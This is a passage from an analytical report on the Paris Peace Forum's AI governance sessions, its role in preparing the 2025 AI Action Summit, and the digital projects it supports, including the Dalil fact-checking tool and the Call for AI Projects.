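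It is harder to agree on what access means. A country can rent computing power and models from foreign companies, or it can build its own capacity. Kallot leaned towards building capacity. In HEC Paris' *Geopolitical and AI Challenges in an Unstable World*, she called the idea that Africa lacks AI talent false and harmful. She said African developers needed computing infrastructure, data and funding, not "top-down solutions". Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power, so closing the divide would also bring them customers. Few others can supply it at scale, so this is no reason to exclude them, but it does raise the question of who would own the data and data centres. The published summary of the panel does not cover that question.

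Tisné saw fragmentation as the main obstacle. "There's no shortage of good projects," he said, but too many of them worked in isolation.

A separate panel examined AI's energy use, with speakers from the International Energy Agency, the European Commission, UNESCO and Exaion, a computing company. Ramos called AI "a glutton for energy" but wanted to use it for environmental purposes, such as saving water, rather than abandon it. Olga Givernet, the French energy minister, argued for a "principle of frugality", with more efficient models and the reuse of heat from data centres. Neither speaker is on record as proposing a target or a rule.

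Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, gave the strongest warning about safety. He thought countries could take different approaches, such as China's separate rules for particular uses of AI and the EU's single broad law. But for military AI and catastrophic risks, he said, international coordination was "our only safeguard". Guterres had made much the same point about weapons six years earlier.

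### The roundtable on voluntary commitments

The roundtable "Trusted AI: First Assessment of Voluntary Corporate Commitments" had the most potential of any session to hold companies to account. Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services took part, along with civil society groups, academics, international organisations and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI.

The Forum reported that the session "publicly assessed" a series of commitments the companies had made in international negotiations or in talks with regulators. It also reported that participants had found ways to bring these commitments closer together, put them into practice and keep them up to date. It did not say what those ways were, which commitments participants examined or how any company had performed. The Forum posted its sessions on YouTube, but there appears to be no written assessment against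 which outsiders could compare the companies' later conduct.

Ramos said at the same edition that "it's easy to draft principles; the real challenge is implementation". One promise that can be checked was made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where all five companies agreed to publish, before the Paris Summit, how they would handle severe risks from their most powerful models. All five met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their frameworks before the roundtable, and Microsoft and Amazon followed in February 2025. The deadline was set in Seoul, so the Forum can claim little credit. Publishing a framework does not show that a company follows it, so Guterres's condition of rigorous monitoring still applies.

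The Forum wrote that the AI Action Summit aimed to "consolidate" the commitments, but the Summit's final statement only noted the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits. It did not strengthen them or create a way to check them.

### How many AI sessions there were

The Paris Peace Forum's *Despite Tough Geopolitical Crosswinds, Global Leaders Advance on AI Governance* (2024) counts "more than ten sessions" on AI. The activity report for the same year lists six public ones. It also places seven of the main day's 34 sessions (21%) under "Digital World", a heading that covers more than AI. The Forum has not explained the difference, but the two AI counts are compatible if the higher one includes private events.

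| AI events at the 2024 edition | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Two panels, a roundtable and three short "spotlight" sessions on the main day | 6 | 6 |
| Three-hour workshop on equal access to AI | 1 | 7 |
| Closed dinners on the AI divide and on European tech after the US election | 2 | 9 |
| Breakfast on women in AI at the foreign ministry | 1 | 10 |
| Dinner for 12 people on AI and cybersecurity | 1 | 11 |

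Eleven is a generous count because the dinner on European tech, which Eurasia Group co-hosted, was about competitiveness as much as AI. The press release is dated 11 November, the day before the workshop, so it must also have included events that had not yet happened.

AI had six public sessions out of 34, or about 18%. Probably only five of them were among the seven "Digital World" sessions, because the activity report describes the sixth, the energy panel, under climate.

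AI's 21% share of the 2024 programme is large for one technology, but it is weak evidence of growth, because a shorter programme can raise AI's share without any more AI sessions. The 2024 edition had one main day, so each session made up about 3% of the programme. In 2023, with 85 or 90 sessions over two days, each made up about 1%, and the Forum would have needed 18 or 19 digital sessions to reach the same share. The clearer change in 2024 was the AI sessions' common purpose, which was to prepare for a government summit three months later.

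### Did the sessions lay the groundwork for the Summit?

The Forum describes itself as the "multi-actor coordinator" of the AI Action Summit, responsible for making it open and inclusive, and says it had a "pivotal role" in preparing and running it.

The Forum and the Summit had close links. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the Summit, held a public conversation with the Forum's president, Ángel Gurría, and hosted the breakfast discussion on women in AI with the Forum. Tisné was by then one of the Summit's thematic envoys. The Summit's team ran the access workshop with the Forum, and participants included governments, philanthropies, technology companies and entrepreneurs from poorer countries. The Forum also ran the Summit's Call for AI Projects.

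But the Summit's agenda was largely in place before the November sessions. The call for projects, which opened in October 2024, already had five themes that matched the Summit's priorities, including work, trust in AI and global governance. The sessions, especially the workshop, could still have influenced what happened under each theme, but there is no published example of a decision they changed. In the Paris Peace Forum's *2025 Activity Report* (2026), Vaïsse describes the Forum's contribution to the Summit as the call for projects and iRAISE, the coalition on AI and children, and does not mention the November debates. It is fair to say that the Forum "helped to prepare" the Summit, but "laid the groundwork" suggests more influence than the evidence supports.

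The "AI Foundation" is the best evidence for a stronger claim. Participants in the access workshop explored creating this body to share AI resources more widely, with the Summit in mind. Tisné founded Current AI, a partnership to fund AI in the public interest, which launched at the Summit in February 2025 with $400 million in initial commitments from governments, foundations and companies.

The workshop seems more likely to have tested and promoted an idea that Current AI's backers were already developing than to have produced it. The resemblance and the personal connection are both strong, but commitments of that size usually take more than three months to arrange, and Tisné was working on public-interest AI for the Summit anyway. The workshop would still have been useful, since a new fund needs allies.

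A small group of people did much of this work. Tisné, Ramos, Sharrock and Vilas Dhar of the McGovern Foundation all spoke on AI at both the 2023 and 2024 editions. Ramos and colleagues of Dhar and Sharrock then helped to select the Summit's projects. People who already know each other can work quickly, which may explain why the French government gave the Forum the job. The reliance on the same people also supports the older complaint that the Forum gathers people who already agree.

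### Safety against access

Critics of the AI Action Summit argued that it neglected the dangers that had led governments to start the summit series at Bletchley Park. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity" and wanted faster action on the risks of advanced AI. Britain, which had hosted the first summit, declined to sign the final statement, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The United States did not sign either, but its objection was nearly the opposite, as Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech.

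The organisers wanted a broader agenda because, they argue, most countries do not build frontier models and have little reason to join a process limited to extreme risks. Safety was still one of the five themes, but the programme now also covered jobs, culture and public benefit. Vaïsse called the emphasis on access "faithful to our North-South DNA". At the Summit he also defended Europe's freedom to make its own rules, saying "We certainly have a right to regulate" in GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025), part of a series made in partnership with Microsoft.

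de Roucy-Rochegonde, who works at Ifri, a founding member that left the Forum in 2024, gives another argument for a wider agenda. She contends that talk of sometimes "outlandish" long-term threats lets large technology companies draw attention away from immediate problems such as discrimination, intellectual property and tax. She also saw the change from "safety" to "action" as a sign of how hard it is to regulate a technology that brings both risks and opportunities.

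The case for access is sound, but it does not resolve the critics' concern about safety. The two problems need different measures, such as stricter testing in California for dangerous models and more data centres in Africa for Kallot's developers, and a summit can work on both. Safety stayed on the agenda in Paris, but the meeting produced a large fund for public-interest AI and nothing comparable on safety, so the critics were right that safety received less weight.

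The Forum paid more attention to safety at its eighth edition, in October 2025. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI and known for warning of its dangers, discussed AI security with Jacinda Ardern and Nicholas Butts of Microsoft. Ardern said AI could help prevent radicalisation but also make it worse, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). In another session, UNICEF, OpenAI and everyone.ai discussed how AI affects children's development. Mathilde Cerioli of everyone.ai warned that the more human AI seems, the more it encourages emotional dependence.

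AI was prominent at that edition, but digital technology no longer had its own main theme. The Paris Peace Forum grouped technology's effects on people with inequality and development. It scheduled its ninth edition for 11 and 12 November 2026.

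## Digital and AI projects chosen for showcase

By the end of 2024 the Paris Peace Forum had shown 515 projects at its annual meetings and chosen about 70 of them for a year of support. A week before the first meeting, it sent a questionnaire to the 121 teams it had selected. Of the 61 that replied, more than 68% said funding was what they most wanted from partnerships with governments, companies and international organisations. The Forum instead offers visibility, introductions and advice, so its project work is worthwhile only if that help leads to money, users or influence that the teams would not have found anyway.

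### How the Forum chooses and supports projects

A normal year has two rounds of selection. The open call for the first edition ran from May to the end of August 2018, and a five-member committee including Lamy and Vaïsse met three times to choose the exhibitors. The next call drew nearly 700 proposals from 115 countries, according to the French Embassy in Singapore's *Second Paris Peace Forum, 12 and 13 November 2019* (2019).

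The selected teams run a stand, pitch their project on a stage, and talk to officials and possible partners. In 2018 the Forum charged a fee for stands, but waived it for 18 teams and helped seven others pay. Visitors to the 2023 edition walked straight into "a sea of kiosks", according to GZERO Media's *At the Paris Peace Forum, grassroots activists highlight urgent issues*.

At the meeting, a jury picks ten of the exhibitors for the Scale-Up Program. The 2018 jury looked for quality, relevance, feasibility and room to grow, and asked whether the Forum's help could make a significant difference. That last test is the most important, but some of the choices are hard to reconcile with it.

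Each of the ten teams sets goals for the year and works on them with two mentors. The Forum's staff introduce the teams to policymakers and funders, and workshops cover pitching, digital communication and advocacy. About 20 people a year serve as mentors, most of them from international organisations, governments and development agencies. The Paris Peace Forum's *Scale-up program* page lists every mentor since 2018, including two Microsoft employees. The Forum offers money only for travel. Its mobility fund, which helps project leaders get to the annual meeting, spent €34,672 in 2024.

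The 2024 edition had no ordinary Space for Solutions, so only the 515 former projects could apply. Staff shortlisted nearly 20, and a jury of five chose ten in a two-hour meeting, or about six minutes per candidate. According to the Paris Peace Forum's lists, all five jurors had been mentors in the previous year's programme, so they knew the work well but were not outsiders. The exhibition returned in October 2025, and the Forum again chose ten projects to support, according to Media India Group.

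### From oversight to tools

The table divides the main digital projects in the Scale-Up Program into those that set rules for technology or monitor the companies that make it, and those that use technology to solve other problems. Digital projects from the 2019 and 2020 editions are harder to trace.

| Chosen in | Project | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Ranking Digital Rights | Scores internet and telecoms companies on privacy and free expression | Rules or oversight |
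| 2018 | Digital Democracy Charter | Proposes reforms to limit the damage that online platforms do to democracy | Rules or oversight |
| 2021 | OECD.AI | Tracks AI policies and promotes the OECD's principles on AI | Rules or oversight |
| 2022 | Global Index on Responsible AI | Compares countries on responsible AI | Rules or oversight |
| 2022 | EmpatIA | Uses AI on public problems in Latin America | Tool or service |
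| 2023 | Data to Policy Navigator | Shows officials how to use new kinds of data in policy | Tool or service |
| 2023 and 2024 | Dalil | Helps fact-checkers find and check doubtful claims | Tool or service |
| 2024 | CyberPeace Builders | Sends volunteer experts to protect NGOs from cyberattacks | Tool or service |
| 2024 | AI for Climate and Biodiversity | Combines AI with Indigenous practices to protect jaguar habitats | Tool or service |

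Most of the projects chosen at first concerned oversight, while most of those chosen since 2023 have been tools. The 2018 choices do not fit L'Humanité's charge, made that same week, that the Forum serves large technology companies. Ranking Digital Rights compares each year how these companies treat their users, and the Digital Democracy Charter, from the philanthropic organisation Luminate, blamed "powerful platform monopolies" for helping to spread disinformation. The spread of cheap AI explains the later move towards tools at least as well as sponsors' preferences would, but nine projects are too few to settle the matter.

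Several of the chosen projects already had powerful backers. OECD.AI belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries with its own access to ministers. The OECD's secretary-general welcomed the Forum's assistance and mentorship in *The Paris Peace Forum, our new partner for trustworthy AI* (Cormann, 2021), but four OECD officials are on the Forum's own list of mentors. The two AI projects of 2022 already had support from IDRC, a Canadian funder of development research.

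The Data to Policy Navigator is a similar case. The UN Development Programme and the German development agency GIZ run the project, and both also supplied mentors that year. According to the Forum, the project's network has trained more than 200 policymakers and has over 350 members in more than 30 countries. That is a useful result, but a UN agency could probably have achieved it without the Forum. Introductions may matter more to the smaller organisations behind CyberPeace Builders and AI for Climate and Biodiversity, which are the CyberPeace Institute in Switzerland and C Minds in Mexico, respectively.

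### Dalil, the project chosen twice

Dalil is the first project that the Forum has supported for a second year. Siren, a technology consultancy in Beirut, built it for Arab fact-checkers, who had almost no tools that worked in Arabic. The European Union paid for much of the development, and eight fact-checking organisations were the first to use it, according to EU Neighbours South's *AI-driven platform launched to accelerate Arabic language fact-checking* (2023). They began using it ten months before the Forum chose it.

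MIT Solve's *Dalil*, Siren's application to a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how the company's Dalil software works. The software collects articles from more than 360 news outlets almost as soon as they come out and groups them by topic. Language models adapted to Arabic then flag subjective wording and rhetorical devices that may be meant to sway the reader. Fact-checkers who find a doubtful claim can use other tools on the site to check an image for signs of forgery or search for earlier copies of it. Dalil mainly helps people find material to check, and they still have to judge whether it is true.

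The application also shows that Dalil badly needed money. It had more than 200 users, none of whom paid. The EU grant had run from 2021 to 2023, and the team had shrunk from eight full-time staff to three. Siren said the cost of access to outside data was a particular burden.

Dalil nevertheless grew during its first year in the programme. It began monitoring news in Serbo-Croatian for the Western Balkans, added social media, and gained a tool for checking legal claims, including those about the laws of war. It also reached the final of the MIT competition. The Paris Peace Forum's *DALIL* page attributes the growth to the Scale-Up Program. Siren Analytics' *Dalil reselected for the Paris Peace Forum Scale-up Program* (2024) praises the mentors and calls the programme a "game-changer", but it also reports that the EU funded the Balkan version and the international organisation of French-speaking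 countries funded the legal tool. Good advice may have helped Siren use these grants well, but without them there would have been much less to advise on.

The Forum's recognition had some value of its own, since Siren cited it in the MIT application as a sign of Dalil's potential. The Forum said Dalil would use the second year to carry out a new strategy, improve its communication and reach a broader audience. It did not explain why this mattered more than giving the place to another team. One plausible reason is that Dalil was changing from a free tool into a product and had not yet found paying customers.

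The Forum later reported more than 400 expert users. By 2026 Siren Analytics was offering Dalil to institutions that want to follow "priority narratives" and plan a response. Its *Information integrity & resilience* page advertises work with more than 30 security and government partners. Such clients could solve the money problem, but they also change what the tool is for, because a ministry can use a journalist's fact-checking software to watch its critics. Siren promises responses that respect rights, but the page does not name the clients who use Dalil.

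None of these accounts includes a measure of how often Dalil is right. Siren wrote in its application that it would "start tracking" the number of fact-checks the platform helped produce, so it had no such count at the time. DW Akademie's *AI in the Middle East* does not cover Dalil but gives reasons for caution. Fact-checkers in the report describe Arabic training data as scarcer and poorer than English data, and a Lebanese team found that its own AI assistant gave made-up answers in a confident tone.

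Such tools can also depend on funding. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* reports that Arab fact-checkers lost access to the British charity's AI tools when the money ran out. Rawan Damen, who heads Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, one of Dalil's original partners, said the loss had reversed their progress. Her comment suggests that Dalil had not replaced those tools.

### The Call for AI Projects

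The Forum made its largest selection of AI projects for the AI Action Summit. The Paris Peace Forum's *Call for AI Projects* (2024) was open from 3 September to 7 October 2024. The Forum's activity report gives October as the launch date, but that was when the call closed. The themes were trust, work, governance (including crisis response), culture and the UN's development goals.

Only organisations could apply, and their projects had to serve the public good, have an international dimension and have reached at least the pilot phase. Applicants could not ask the Forum for money. Winners received a stand at the Summit, a chance to speak and a label from the Forum. They paid their own travel costs unless they obtained a grant.

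The call drew 770 applications from 111 countries. The Forum chose 50, or about 6.5%, compared with 14% for its first exhibition in 2018. It announced them on 16 January 2025, a month later than planned and 25 days before the Summit. Its press release, *AI Action Summit* (2025), describes each project in one line, which allows a rough count by purpose.

| Purpose | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
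| Apply AI to another problem | 34 | Cervical cancer screening, locust warnings, lesson planning |
| Govern AI or limit its harms | 11 | AI Standards Hub, AI Risk Repository, a project to organise content moderators in Kenya |
| Build shared resources for AI | 3 | Mozilla Common Voice, which collects speech in many languages |
| Mixed or unclear | 2 | An Arab newsroom's AI strategy and code of ethics |

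A few projects could fit in a different row, but AI applications would still outnumber governance projects by about three to one. Even under the Forum's own governance heading, only seven of the 14 projects are about governing AI. The others include a tool for tracking homelessness in London. The entry rules partly explain the imbalance, because they excluded general frameworks and academic work without a plan for implementation, and much AI governance work takes one of those forms. The selection suited a summit about public benefit better than it suited an organisation focused on global governance.

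The Forum stressed that 22 of the 28 countries represented were in the Global South, but 26 of the 50 projects came from Europe or North America. Several of those 26 were for Africa, including support for Senegal's national AI strategy (listed under France) and a fund for African languages in AI (listed under the United States).

Fabienne Hara, the Forum's deputy director general, chaired the nine-member selection committee. One member, Teresa Hutson, was a corporate vice president of Microsoft, which also has a seat on the Forum's Executive Committee. Microsoft's AI for Good team had helped to develop one of the winners, a system that sorts conflict reports for mine clearance. Another member, Fabrizio Scrollini, was a head of the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which develops fAIr, a winning mapping tool. There appears to be no public record of whether either member recused themselves.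 These links do not prove favouritism, since organisations that know the field well are likely to provide both judges and applicants.

The Forum already knew some of the winners. These included Dalil and a successor to EmpatIA, which had moved from studying AI in Latin America to giving the region's organisations a say in global rules. A third winner, Tech4Nature Mexico, monitors jaguars, much like the C Minds project that the Forum had chosen in November.

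Little is known about what the Summit did for the 50 projects. GZERO Media's *Groundbreaking AI projects showcased at AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) publicized DISHA, a UN project that compares satellite images from before and after a disaster to find damage. The clearest success is everyone.ai, which went on to lead the coalition on AI and children with the Forum. Because the partner was the Forum itself, this is weak evidence of whether a stand at the Summit attracts other partners.

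### Whether the support makes a difference

After the 2024 edition, 94% of project leaders told the Forum that taking part would help their project, and 88% judged the benefits to be worth the cost. The Forum did not say how many people responded. If every respondent answered both questions, the percentages fit 16 or 17 responses, or about twice as many, but not all 42 project leaders who attended. With 16 or 17 responses, the gap between the two percentages is one person. The survey recorded the leaders' expectations, not later results. The Forum had also just selected these leaders, paid for some of their trips and introduced them to ministers.

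The Forum's reviews of the programme have similar limits, because the Forum writes them itself and relies heavily on project leaders and mentors. The Paris Peace Forum's *2022-23 SCUP Program End-Term Review* (2024), for example, includes a page on which participants sum up the programme in one word.

A mentor joined the board of IBBIS, a biosecurity group, after advising it for a year, so the programme plainly created a lasting connection. In 2024 the Forum supported five of its projects for the Earthshot Prize, an international environmental award. Several reached the advanced stages, but none reached the last one. At the 2024 edition, the Forum's matchmaking service arranged 14 meetings with senior participants for 20 projects, or fewer than one per project.

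The Forum could easily collect better evidence. In 2024 it turned down nearly ten shortlisted candidates that its staff had judged good enough for the jury. It could follow them and the ten winners for three years and compare how much money they raised, how many users they gained and whether they still existed. For oversight projects, it could record whether a government or company changed a rule because of their work. Drawing lots among candidates that the jury finds equally strong would be an even fairer test, since any later difference between the groups would be more likely to come from the support than from the jury's skill in picking winners. The AI call would provide a larger sample, with 720 unsuccessful applicants whose contact details the Forum already has.
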